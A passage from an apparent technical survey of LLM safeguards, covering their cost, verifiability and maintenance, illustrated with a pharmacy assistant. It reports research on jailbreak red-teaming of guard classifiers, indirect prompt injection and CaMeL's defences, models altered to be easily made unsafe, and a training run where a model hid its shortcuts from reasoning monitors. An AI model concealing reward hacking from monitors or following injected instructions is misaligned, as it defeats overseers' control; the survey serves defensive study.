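| Reminders only | 12.0% | 7.0% | 16.9% | 0.925 |
| Self-Guard | 4.8% | 3.0% | 12.9% | 0.893 |

The reminders cut attack success on plain requests by 28.8 percentage points, and the vector cut it by another 7.2. The vector also lowered the XSTest score from 0.925 to 0.893, so an operator who worries more about needless refusals than about determined attackers might prefer the reminders alone. Two of the fine-tuned models did better than Self-Guard on plain requests but worse against the adaptive attack.

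Zheng and colleagues report that Self-Guard performed about as well as the unprotected model on competition mathematics and difficult science questions. AlphaSteer reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 92.2% to 65.8%, even though its edits should be close to zero for harmless requests like these. Small errors may have built up over long chains of reasoning, or the settings may have been wrong for this model.

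Self-Guard also steers harmless requests, so its good results show that steering doesn't have to ruin a reasoning model's mathematics. One difference is that its vector comes from the effect of a prompt on the same model. This may keep the edit close to changes the model already makes in normal use, although the experiments don't isolate this as the cause.

The pharmacy can't rely on any of these averages for its own assistant, but it can run a small version of the same test. The staff could collect 200 ordinary questions with known answers, including some calculations, and ask the assistant each one with and without the safeguard. They should compare the answers question by question. If 12 correct answers become wrong and 10 wrong ones become correct, the overall score falls by only one percentage point, but 12 out of 200 customers would get a worse answer. Because a model's answers can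 vary between runs, the staff should also run the assistant twice without the safeguard to see how many answers change anyway.

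## Computational cost

A safeguard can make an assistant slower or more expensive to run even if it leaves the answers intact. Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation once, and the trained model then needs about as much computation to run as before. A safety prompt needs no training, but the model has to process it with every question. Which method uses less computation overall depends on how many questions the model will answer.

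### The break-even point

If training takes $C$ operations and a prompt adds $c$ operations to each query, the two cost the same after $C/c$ queries. Engineers usually estimate both figures from the number of weights. Reading one token takes about 2 operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training on one token takes about 6, because computing the gradient takes another 4. For a model with $N$ weights, $D$ training tokens and $k$ extra prompt tokens,

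$$n = \frac{C}{c} = \frac{6ND}{2Nk} = \frac{3D}{k}$$

Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens requires $6 \times 8 \times 10^9 \times 10^7 = 4.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations. A 130-token safety prompt adds $2 \times 8 \times 10^9 \times 130 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{12}$ operations to each query, so its total matches that of fine-tuning after about 230,000 queries. With an 810-token prompt, the totals match after about 37,000 queries. These query counts don't depend on the model's size, because the number of weights cancels out.

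Both prompt lengths come from methods that Si and colleagues tested. The Llama 2 system prompt added about 130 tokens to each input, and Goal Prioritization added about 810. Ten million training tokens is also realistic. Guan and colleagues trained with DPO twice on 5,406 pairs of answers, which makes 21,624 answers to process, or 10 million tokens if each request and answer together average about 460.

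Suppose the pharmacy's assistant receives 500 questions a day. A 130-token rule would take more than 15 months to use as much computation as the fine-tuning. If the review lasts a week, the rule will have used about 1.5% as much. At a national chain with 100,000 questions a day, the rule would match the fine-tuning's computation on the third day.

Simple activation steering largely avoids the trade-off. Computing a steering vector requires running the model on a few hundred examples, without computing gradients. Applying the vector at one layer of a typical 8-billion-weight model takes about 4,000 additions per token, compared with the 16 billion operations the model already performs.

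### Caching, data and testing

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. LoRA reduces the 6 operations to about 4, because the trainer can skip the gradients for the frozen weights. Ordinary DPO needs about 8, because the starting model also has to process each answer. Producing the training text can also add computation. If a model with 32 billion weights writes it, the writing takes more computation than the fine-tuning.

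| Assumption | Break-even with a 130-token prompt | Break-even with an 810-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 231,000 queries | 37,000 queries |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 154,000 | 25,000 |
| DPO on all the weights | 308,000 | 49,000 |
| A 32-billion-weight model writes the training text | 538,000 | 86,000 |
| Caching removes 90% of the prompt's cost | 2.3 million | 370,000 |

Prompt caching makes the largest difference here. When every conversation starts with the same system prompt, the program can store the model's intermediate results for those tokens and reuse them. Later tokens still draw on the stored results, so some computation remains. The 90% in the table is only an illustration. Caching works only for text that comes before anything that varies, so the model has to process a reminder from scratch each time it follows a customer's message.

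A trained model can also lose its advantage by writing more. If it writes 130 tokens of safety reasoning before each answer, it uses at least as much extra computation as a model that reads a 130-token prompt, so it never recovers the computation spent on training.

Automatic re-testing with 1,000 questions of 400 tokens each, including the answers, takes about 1.3% as much computation as the fine-tuning, so it barely changes the result. A processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second would finish the fine-tuning in 80 minutes, at a rental cost of a few dollars. Expert testing is far more expensive. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paid $95,000 to outsiders it had invited to attack an early pair of guard models. For a small operator, the staff time needed to write examples and check answers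 will probably matter more than the computation, whichever approach it chooses.

### Time and memory on a real machine

An operation count gives equal weight to reading and writing a token, but writing is much slower because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time. Si and colleagues measured the time that Llama-2-7B took to answer MT-Bench questions on one A100 graphics processor. The last column shows the total time divided by the length of the answer.

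| Method | Input tokens | Answer tokens | Total time | Time per answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 324 | 8.62 s | 27 ms |
| System prompt | 216 | 300 | 8.45 s | 28 ms |
| Goal Prioritization | 896 | 240 | 8.16 s | 34 ms |
| CAA, refusal vector | 86 | 403 | 10.77 s | 27 ms |
| CAA, truthfulness vector | 86 | 301 | 8.00 s | 27 ms |
| DoLa, lower layers | 86 | 235 | 10.36 s | 44 ms |
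| ROSE | 410 | 356 | 19.31 s | 54 ms |

Answer length explains why the total time fell with the system prompt and rose by 25% with the refusal vector. With the refusal vector, answers were 24% longer, and the time per token hardly changed. With the system prompt, each token took slightly longer, but answers were 7% shorter. DoLa, which compares predictions from different layers, took 65% longer per token but added only 20% to the total time because its answers were shorter.

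ROSE, a form of contrastive decoding, takes about twice as long per token because it runs the model twice. Shorter answers would not remove this per-token slowdown.

The time per token is less reliable for Goal Prioritization. Si and colleagues counted only the tokens in the final response, but this method first prompts the model for an internal safety check. If the model wrote that check separately, the calculation divides the time by too few tokens.

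Total time also matters because an operator pays for longer answers, but it has to be judged alongside answer quality. Llama-2-7B's conversation rating fell from 6.96 to 5.88 with the system prompt, so some of the time saved may have come from refusals or less complete answers. Counting the shorter answers as a saving would raise the break-even point for the 130-token prompt from about 230,000 to 280,000 queries.

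Memory limits how many conversations one processor can handle at once. The unprotected model occupied 25.7 GB before it started generating text and needed up to 0.66 GB more during generation. This extra memory rose to 0.82 GB with the system prompt, 1.37 GB with Goal Prioritization and 1.66 GB with ROSE. Steering methods can differ greatly in memory use. A CAA vector took up about 0.1 MB, while the truthfulness version of SEA needed another 2.7 GB before generation began.

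### The first Constitutional Classifiers

The computation a guard model adds depends mostly on its size. If the guard reads the same text as the main model, the fractional increase is roughly the guard's number of weights divided by the main model's. The largest LEG guard, with 304 million weights, would add less than 4% to the computation of an 8-billion-weight model. A guard as large as the main model would roughly double the total.

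In January 2025, Anthropic described a system with two guard models, one that checks the user's input and one that checks the main model's output. The developers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes examples of each kind, other programs translate and rephrase them, and the developers train the guards on the results. The output guard updates its score after every token and can stop an answer partway through, so users don't have to wait for it to check the complete answer.

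Sharma and colleagues tested a version with two guards made from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which protected the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. The system used 23.7% more compute than the unguarded model. It blocked more than 95% of a set of adversarial requests, compared with 14% for the model alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points.

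The 23.7% is an estimate based on Anthropic's prices per token, not a measurement of time or operations. It assumes ideal caching, which would make a guard prompt with 32 examples cost no more than one without examples. The sampled exchanges averaged about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens, so input made up about 97% of the text the guards processed. The added percentage should be smaller for a service with short questions and long answers, because processing an answer costs less than generating it.

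These figures also describe a later system than the one the paid testers attacked. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking an earlier prototype, and no single method obtained answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far less practical than the later version.

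### A probe as the first check

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced computation by checking most conversations only lightly. The original output guard classified answers without the questions, and testers found attacks that exploited this. The researchers first tried a single larger guard that processed both together, which was more robust but used 50% more computation.

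They then arranged two checks in a cascade, in which a cheap first check sends only suspicious exchanges to an expensive second one. If the checks cost $C_1$ and $C_2$ and the first passes on a share $p$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$C = C_1 + p\,C_2$$

In one version, the first guard used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. Together, the two guards used about $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times the compute that the second guard would have needed to check all the traffic, and the first guard accounted for more than three-quarters of that.

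The final version replaces the first guard with a probe on the main model's activations. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the previous figure. For the exchanges it passes on, the program combines both scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{guard}}$$

Combining the probe with the guard worked better than using either alone in tests on recorded attacks. One likely reason is that the probe's scores correlated less with the guard's than two text guards' scores did with each other.

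The next table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Cost relative to the earlier design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
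| One guard that reads both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then larger guard | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then guard | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the earlier guards' compute, not the main model's. If the earlier guards added 23.7% to the main model's compute, the new system would add $0.035 \times 23.7\% \approx 0.8\%$. This conversion is rough because Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design with different guards and used it to protect a newer model. The probe accounts for only part of the savings, since an updated version of the larger guard and a more efficient program had already reduced compute by a factor of three.

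The refusal rates are also not directly comparable. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged during a month of real traffic, whereas the 0.38% from 2025 was an increase over the unguarded model's refusals in a small sample. The rebuilt version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of queries, so the probe accounts for much less of the improvement than the two headline figures suggest. Both intermediate systems refused even fewer queries, although the measurements cover different periods and models.

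The security results are encouraging, but the counts are small. If testers had found one more serious vulnerability in the final system, its rate would have doubled, slightly exceeding the rate for the two intermediate systems. Still, in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, no attack got the final system to answer all eight questions with half the usual detail.

Both generations are plug-and-play, but the guards and the probe all required training. The second generation also reads the model's activations, so an operator who rents a model through a text interface couldn't build it. An operator who switched to another model would have to train a new probe but could keep a text guard.

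### How cheap is a probe?

Guan and colleagues estimated that, for an average exchange, the 4-billion-weight text monitor Qwen3Guard added $3.42 \times 10^{12}$ operations and their rolling probe added $4.53 \times 10^6$, a ratio of about 760,000. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the ratio is only about 21,000, mainly because their probe reads every layer instead of one. Reading every layer gave them the best protection and still added very little computation.

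The savings for the whole system are smaller than these ratios imply. Qwen3Guard would add about 12% to the computation of the 32-billion-weight model it was monitoring. Replacing it with a probe would save nearly all of that 12%, which matters to a large service but might not to the pharmacy.

The advantage also disappears if the probe can't use activations that the main model has already computed. For example, the separate model in Guan and colleagues' blocking test had 32 billion weights, so it needed more than twice as many operations to read each token as the original 14-billion-weight model. A 4-billion-weight text guard would have needed less than 30% as many as the original model.

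### Guards that write out their reasoning

Some guards generate an explanation before their verdict, which makes them much slower. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) speeds up a guard that generates arguments for a harmless reading of a prompt, then for a harmful one, and then compares the two. The faster version, LR-Guard, replaces this written reasoning with 32 special tokens that the model processes in parallel. Training makes the activations at those tokens resemble the activations from the original guard's written reasoning.

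LR-Guard was 19.4 times as fast as the original guard when it handled one prompt at a time and 10.9 times as fast with batches of 50, with about the same classification scores. It can still write an explanation on request, but this takes additional computation. Like some other plug-and-play guards, LR-Guard needs training. Islam and colleagues trained the adapters both on labelled prompts and on examples from the original guard.

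The pharmacy can save time without training anything by building its own small cascade. Its program could search each conversation for the drug's names and run the slower draft check only when it finds one. If 2% of conversations mention the drug, the check uses about a fiftieth of the computation it would need for all of them, and the other customers don't wait for it. The search should cover earlier messages and common misspellings, because the draft check won't run on any conversation the search misses.

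## What can be checked and what can be proved

A pharmacist can read the list of drug names that triggers the pharmacy's draft check, notice a missing misspelling and add it. The check itself is harder to inspect, because it depends on what a model classifies as a dose. Both are add-on modules, so add-ons vary in how easy they are to inspect, and the common claim that they are more verifiable than trained or steered models is too simple.

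"Verifiable" has three meanings in these debates: a person can read the rule, tests predict how the system will behave in use, or somebody has proved a property for every possible input. A safeguard can be verifiable in one sense and not in another. Anyone can read a system prompt, but reading it doesn't reveal how often the model will follow it. Tests can measure how many harmful requests a guard model catches, even though nobody can read its weights as a rule.

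### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose the staff ask the assistant $n$ questions about the drug's dose and it refuses every one. If it really fails with probability $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 questions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. If ten customers a day ask for the dose, a 1% rate would mean one wrong answer every ten days. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 questions without a failure. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) argues that the most risk-sensitive systems need roughly this level of reliability, and that nobody can feasibly test for it.

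The formula also assumes that customers' questions resemble the test questions. A customer who keeps rewording a question until the assistant complies may find failures much more often than the test suggests.

### Prompts, weights and vectors

A proof would avoid both problems, but the last step of a language model makes one hard to get. Softmax turns the score $z_i$ of each token into the probability

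$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} > 0$$

A language model ends with softmax, which gives every token some chance of coming next, so the model could produce any sentence, including "Take two tablets twice a day." Prompting, fine-tuning and steering can make that sentence extremely unlikely but can't rule it out, because the model still ends with softmax. Many programs discard the least likely tokens, but they use the model's own scores to choose which. A small enough probability is harmless in practice. If the assistant gave a dose once in a million questions, a pharmacy with 500 questions a day would wait more than five years on average for the first one, but the staff could not prove that the rate was so low.

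The weights of a model fine-tuned on the pharmacy's rule are also unreadable, and no single weight contains the name of the drug. The staff can read the training examples, but experiments on emergent misalignment showed that training on examples can change a model's behaviour far outside their subject.

A steering vector is easier to inspect, since an engineer can look up the examples, layer and strength behind it. Some facts about it are even provable. Projection, for instance, always removes the whole component along a direction $u$ of length one:

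$$u \cdot h' = u \cdot h - (u \cdot h)(u \cdot u) = 0$$

This holds for every input, but only for the activation at that layer. Later layers may recreate the component. The vector may also have effects that its label doesn't describe, as when the vector for JSON output weakened refusals.

Program rules are the exception. They can be proved to hold, because the program applies them whatever the model writes. If the program withholds every draft that contains a number followed by "tablets", no such draft can reach a customer. The proof covers only that pattern of characters, so a draft that gives the dose as "a couple after breakfast" would still get through. The pharmacy cares about what a draft means, but Ball and colleagues' theorem shows that no efficient filter can judge free text safely for every possible model.

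| Measure | Can a person read the rule? | What can someone prove? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes, but not how the model will respond to it | Nothing about obedience |
| Program rule | Yes | That every action passing through the program obeys it |
| Guard model | Only its written policy, if it has one | That the program acts on its label, but not that the label is right |
| Fine-tuned weights | No, only the training examples | So far, average accuracy in small networks |
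| Steering vector | Partly, through its examples and settings | The size and direction of the edit at one layer |

The pharmacy can make program rules more useful by asking for less free text. If customers choose their medicine from a menu, the program can identify the drug without interpreting a sentence. It could then show a fixed notice in place of any dose for that drug. The staff could prove that the notice always appears, but the assistant would be less convenient.

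### How CaMeL limits an agent

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies program rules to agents that read other people's text. In indirect prompt injection, an e-mail or web page contains instructions aimed at the agent, which the model can treat as coming from its user. CaMeL limits what such instructions can affect, without trying to recognise them.

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant to read a doctor's letter and order the repeat prescription named in it. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

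1. A "privileged" model receives the customer's request and a description of the tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program that opens the letter, extracts the name of the medicine and places the order.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs this program line by line.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the letter and returns the name. It has no tools, so it can't act on anything else in the letter.
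4. The interpreter labels the name with where it came from and who may read it. Before placing the order, it runs a policy, a short function that uses the labels to allow or refuse the call.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can follow only a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Data from the letter can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but can't add a new one. If the plan has no step that e-mails the customer's records, nothing in the letter can add one.

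The letter can still change the value that the quarantined model returns. If that value is the wrong medicine, the order goes ahead unless a policy stops it. The pharmacy could allow only medicines already on the customer's repeat list, but that policy wouldn't stop a wrong choice from the list. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the privileged model understood the request.

CaMeL would do little to enforce the pharmacy's original rule, because it treats the user as trusted, and the user is the person pressing for a dose. A program rule that blocks dose look-ups for the drug still works, because it applies no matter who asks.

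### Gaps in the guarantee

A guarantee holds only as far as the program tracks the data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that no theorem shows CaMeL's tracking to be complete, and they describe ways for information to escape the tracking. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents that each use CaMeL, although an extended version reduced attack success to 0.0% in their tests.

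Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose security theorems a computer has checked. The theorems cover the same interpreter that calls the language model, so no unproved version is in use. Roughly, they guarantee that changing secret inputs can't change public results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The same holds for untrusted inputs and trusted results. In tests on banking tasks, attacks on their agent succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. An occasional attack can still succeed because the theorems rule out only the data flows that a policy forbids.

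Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a method in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that checks an agent's code before it runs. The agent writes in a restricted form of the Scala programming language, in which each function's type records what the function can access. Confidential data arrives in a wrapper that accepts only functions with no access to files, networks or other tools. The compiler rejects any other function, so the agent can compute with the data but can't send it anywhere. This holds for every input if the compiler, the tool library and the system that runs the code are all correct. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that untrusted text can still influence the agent, and that their method only stops this influence from leading to a forbidden action.

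### The tasks that CaMeL completes

Restrictions also block legitimate work. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with a small Claude model writing the plans. CaMeL completed 49 of them, or 51%. In another 22, CaMeL allowed the plan, but the plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. A security policy blocked most of the remaining 26.

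*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a lower figure for an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of the same 97 tasks (30%), while none of 629 attacks succeeded. The paper's own system completed 59 tasks but let a few attacks through. Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its completion rate on banking tasks. The rate depends on the model, the policies and how researchers connect the system to the benchmark, so neither 51% nor 30% is a fixed property of CaMeL. Still, an operator should expect to lose a substantial share of tasks in return for the guarantee.

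Some of that loss comes from checking each tool call only when the agent reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a stage that checks the whole plan before it starts. They turn the plan into a diagram of possible steps and use a model checker, a program that searches every path through such a diagram. The pharmacy might require

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{order medicine} \Rightarrow \text{approval already requested})$$

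where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every step of every path". If a path breaks the rule, the model checker returns that path, and the privileged model can use it to repair the plan.

In a test scenario about computer security, the new stage caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the gap shows what the method is for more than how much better it is in general. The stage could fully check only 22 of 28 existing CaMeL policies, because the others depend on facts that emerge during the run. It can prove that the agent will request the pharmacist's approval before an order, but not that the pharmacist will read the request carefully.

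### A small verified network beside a large model

In CaMeL, people write the rules that the program enforces. Corsi and colleagues instead verify a small neural network that has learned to act safely. In FEARL, their system for robots, a large model summarizes camera images and instructions as a short list of numbers, $z$. The small network uses $z$ and simple sensor readings, $s$, such as distances to obstacles, to choose the robot's action.

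The small network has two layers of 32 units each, which is small enough for existing verification tools. A typical requirement is that the robot must not move forward when the sensors show an obstacle just ahead. Formally, for a set of sensor readings $R$,

$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; \text{action}(s, z) \notin \text{unsafe actions} \quad \text{for every } z \in [-1,1]^d$$

where $d$ is the length of the list $z$. A mathematical function at the end of the large model keeps each number between −1 and 1, so "every $z$" includes anything the large model could possibly send. The large model may misread the scene completely without breaking the requirement.

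The verification tool divides the possible inputs into a certified region, where the small network's own choices are safe, and the rest. In the rest, a conventional program called a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. The figures below come from simulations:

| Task | Inputs certified | Success rate without → with shield | Safety violations without → with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
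| Simple two-dimensional arena | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Indoor navigation, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% |
| Indoor navigation, off-the-shelf robot model | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% |
| Outdoor navigation | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% |

The shield usually lowered the success rate only slightly, but with the off-the-shelf model the rate fell by 11.9 percentage points, although the shield replaced only about 1% of actions. In 18 runs with a physical robot, the collision rate was 0% with the shield and 27.8% without it.

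The zeros in the table are test results. The proved statement is weaker, because the verification tool relies on sampling. In the simulations, it aimed for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is actually unsafe. That 0.5% is a share of the possible inputs, and a robot may spend much of its time in a small part of them. Corsi and colleagues bound the violation rate by

$$\text{violation rate} \le \rho \, m \, V$$

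where $\rho$ is the unsafe share of the certified region, $V$ is the certified share of all inputs, and $m$ measures how concentrated the robot's time is, with 1 for an even spread. For the custom indoor model, an even spread gives a bound of $0.005 \times 1 \times 0.789 \approx 0.4\%$. If the robot met some inputs ten times as often as an even spread would imply, the bound would rise to about 4%.

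The method also needs requirements that can be stated in terms of simple sensor readings. Corsi and colleagues leave out rules such as not placing a glass near the edge of a table, because the robot would first have to recognise the glass. The pharmacy's rule has the same difficulty, because no simple sensor can detect whether a sentence is a request for a dose. A network that could detect this would itself have to understand language.

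*Safin-1.5* (Safin Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) translates ordinary language into logic. A program can then check every step of a proof, but only from the premises in the translation. If the translation drops a condition or gets a word wrong, the proof can be correct at every step and still not apply to the original question.

### Certified changes to the weights

An operator who fine-tunes a model would like to know in advance that the update won't undo earlier safety work. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region $T$ around the current weights in which every set of weights $\theta'$ keeps the average error on an earlier task below a limit $\delta$:

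$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{error}(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T$$

Once the region $T$ is known, any fine-tuning method can produce the new weights. If they fall outside $T$, the program moves them to the nearest point inside, so the guarantee holds whatever data went into the update.

A small example shows how to certify a region of weights. Suppose a classifier flags a request when $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ is positive. Its weights are $(2, -1)$, and the proposed region allows $w_1$ from 1.7 to 2.3 and $w_2$ from −1.2 to −0.8. For a harmful request with $x = (1, 1)$, the lowest possible score is $1.7 - 1.2 = 0.5$, so every classifier in the region flags it. For another harmful request with $x = (1, 2)$, the lowest score is $1.7 - 2.4 = -0.7$, so some classifiers in the region would miss it and the certificate has to count it as an error. If later training proposed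 the weights $(2.6, -0.9)$, the program would change them to $(2.3, -0.9)$ to keep them in the region.

The certificate also has to allow for a limited number of examples. With $N$ held-out examples and 95% confidence, the worst error on the sample must be below the limit by a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 examples, the margin for sampling error is about 3.9 percentage points, so guaranteeing 90% accuracy requires a worst-case accuracy of at least 93.9% on the sample.

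Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on language tasks such as classifying hate speech. They used frozen large models to turn texts into lists of numbers, and certified updates only to a single layer on top. The certificates guaranteed useful accuracy on the original task, and the classifiers could still learn new tasks. Certifying an update to a whole chat model would be much harder, because the ranges of possible values widen from layer to layer in a deep network. To keep the final range narrow, the method may have to freeze the early layers almost completely.

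A guarantee about an average is also a weak guarantee of safety. A classifier guaranteed to recognise 95% of dosing questions could still miss every question about children, if those made up 5% of the total. The guarantee covers questions like those in the sample, so it doesn't extend to questions worded in a new way. And somebody who has the weights can leave out the step that moves an update back into the region.

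### A commitment that a program can check

Even if nobody can read a rule in a model's weights, training can make the model write down what it is about to do. In *AUDITPLAN*, Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026) train a model to write a short plan before each answer. The plan has fixed fields for the type of request (harmless, an attempt to obtain harmful content, or an attempt to extract confidential text), the intended action and any constraints. The program hides the plan from the user and stores it for auditors.

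The training uses reinforcement learning, and the central part of the reward depends on the plan as well as the answer:

$$g = \begin{cases} +2 & \text{correct plan, safe answer} \\ -0.5 & \text{wrong plan, safe answer} \\ -2 & \text{correct plan, unsafe answer} \\ 0 & \text{wrong plan and unsafe answer, or unreadable plan} \end{cases}$$

A model that refuses everything would often be safe for the wrong reason, and it would lose half a point each time it was. The reward also penalises unsafe answers and unreadable plans. Without a penalty, unreadable plans would score better than some readable ones.

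The next table compares four ways of training the same 3-billion-weight model. Before any of this training, the attack success rate was 63.0%.

| Training | Attack success | Over-refusal | Stated action matches answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 20.5% | 15.6% | – |
| Free-form explanation, then answer | 18.9% | 9.8% | 68.1% |
| Plan and answer, scored separately | 24.0% | 11.0% | 65.2% |
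| AuditPlan's combined reward | 11.6% | 2.0% | 80.1% |

The third and fourth rows make the fairest comparison, because only the reward differs between them. Tying the reward for the answer to the plan halved attack success and reduced over-refusal by even more. The test used fixed, single messages, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt over a conversation.

The plan is less reliable as an audit record. In about one case in five, the model's answer didn't match the action stated in the plan, and the model identified the type of request correctly only 72% of the time. A program can prove that a plan contains the word "refuse", but not that the model interpreted the request correctly. Jampani and colleagues acknowledge that their checks are not semantic proofs of safety.

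They suggest that a program could replace an answer with a refusal when the answer contradicts the plan. This would make the commitment binding, but something would still have to judge whether the answer complies with the request. About 17% of the plans were unreadable, so a program that refused whenever it couldn't read the plan could also turn away many customers with harmless requests.

### Models that pass the same tests

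Because proofs cover so little of what a chat model does, operators mostly rely on tests. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) show that two models can do equally well on safety tests while one is much easier to make unsafe. They altered three open models, each with 2 to 3 billion weights, so that they would be easier to make unsafe. The altered models refused plainly harmful requests at least as reliably as the originals, and did neither consistently better nor consistently worse on adversarial requests.

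Small, targeted changes to the activations made the altered models comply with 54% to 86% of harmful requests, compared with 3% to 48% for the originals. Random changes of the same size had little effect. Under harmful fine-tuning, the altered models also reached high compliance within five training steps, while the originals took 10 to 25.

Jiang and colleagues prove that models like these can exist, but they don't claim that ordinary training produces them. The result matters most for models with published weights, because other people can change their internals. It also fits Guan and colleagues' finding that, after harmless fine-tuning, DPO's protection lasted in one model and almost vanished in another, though both had started with similarly low attack success rates. An operator who plans to fine-tune or steer a model should therefore try small changes on the candidate models before choosing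 one.

Looking at activations without changing them may not be enough. In the same study, a probe that separated refusals from harmful answers almost perfectly gave the altered models the same scores as the originals. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tried a related check on 14 models, some of which other developers had altered to refuse less. It measures how far apart a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests are:

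$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

Here each $\mu$ is a group's average along the direction between the two groups, and $\sigma$ is the typical spread within a group. The check classified 10 of the 14 models correctly. Models with greater separation tended to give fewer harmful answers, but the correlation was moderate (−0.55). One altered model had a separation of 5.45, well above the 3.5 threshold for counting as intact, yet complied with 97% of harmful requests. It apparently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer refused them. A scan like this takes less than a minute and can flag some altered models, but passing it doesn't show that a model is safe.

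### Written reasoning as evidence

Reasoning models seem easier to check because they write out their steps in ordinary language. Several safeguards, including SafeThink, depend on this text, so they work only if the model writes down the steps that matter.

Training can make a model less likely to disclose its shortcuts in its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, while the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the penalty had worked.

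Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same caution applies to add-on checks. A monitor that only reads the reasoning puts no training pressure on the model, but if a developer later uses its scores as a training penalty, the model may learn to avoid the wording the monitor catches. AuditPlan also trains the text that auditors read, but it rewards accurate plans over innocent-looking ones. It can do this only for training requests whose correct label is known.

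Staff can check the model's reasoning against records that the model doesn't write. The pharmacy's program can log every database look-up and every message sent to a customer. If the assistant's reasoning mentions only opening hours but the log shows a dose look-up, the staff know the reasoning is incomplete and can examine the answer itself.

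## Changing the rules after release

The pharmacy has to change its assistant tonight to stop it giving doses for the drug under review, and again when the review ends. The supplier will also eventually withdraw the underlying model, and the staff will have to make their rules work on its replacement.

### One rule in six places

| Approach | What the staff edit | What they re-test | How they undo it | What a new model requires |
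|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A few sentences | Every kind of question | Restore the old text | The same text, tested again |
| Program rule | A condition and a list of names | Look-ups for this drug | Delete the rule | Little, if the tools stay the same |
| Guard that reads a policy | The written policy | The guard's labels on sample drafts | Restore the old policy | The same guard, tested on the new model's drafts |
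| Trained guard | Labelled examples, then the guard's weights | The guard's labels on sample drafts | Reload the old guard | The same guard, tested on the new model's drafts |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples, then the model's weights | Every kind of question | Reload the old weights or remove the adapter | New training |
| Steering vector with a probe | Examples, layer, strength and threshold | Every kind of question | Set the strength to zero | A new vector and a new probe |

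How much re-testing a change needs depends on how many answers it can affect. A rule that blocks dose look-ups for one drug can't alter an answer about opening hours, so a few dozen questions may be enough to re-test it. A new sentence in the system prompt goes into every conversation, and new weights can affect any answer. A steering vector can also affect any answer if its probe triggers it by mistake. After those changes, the staff should rerun the whole test set, including ordinary questions and adversarial requests.

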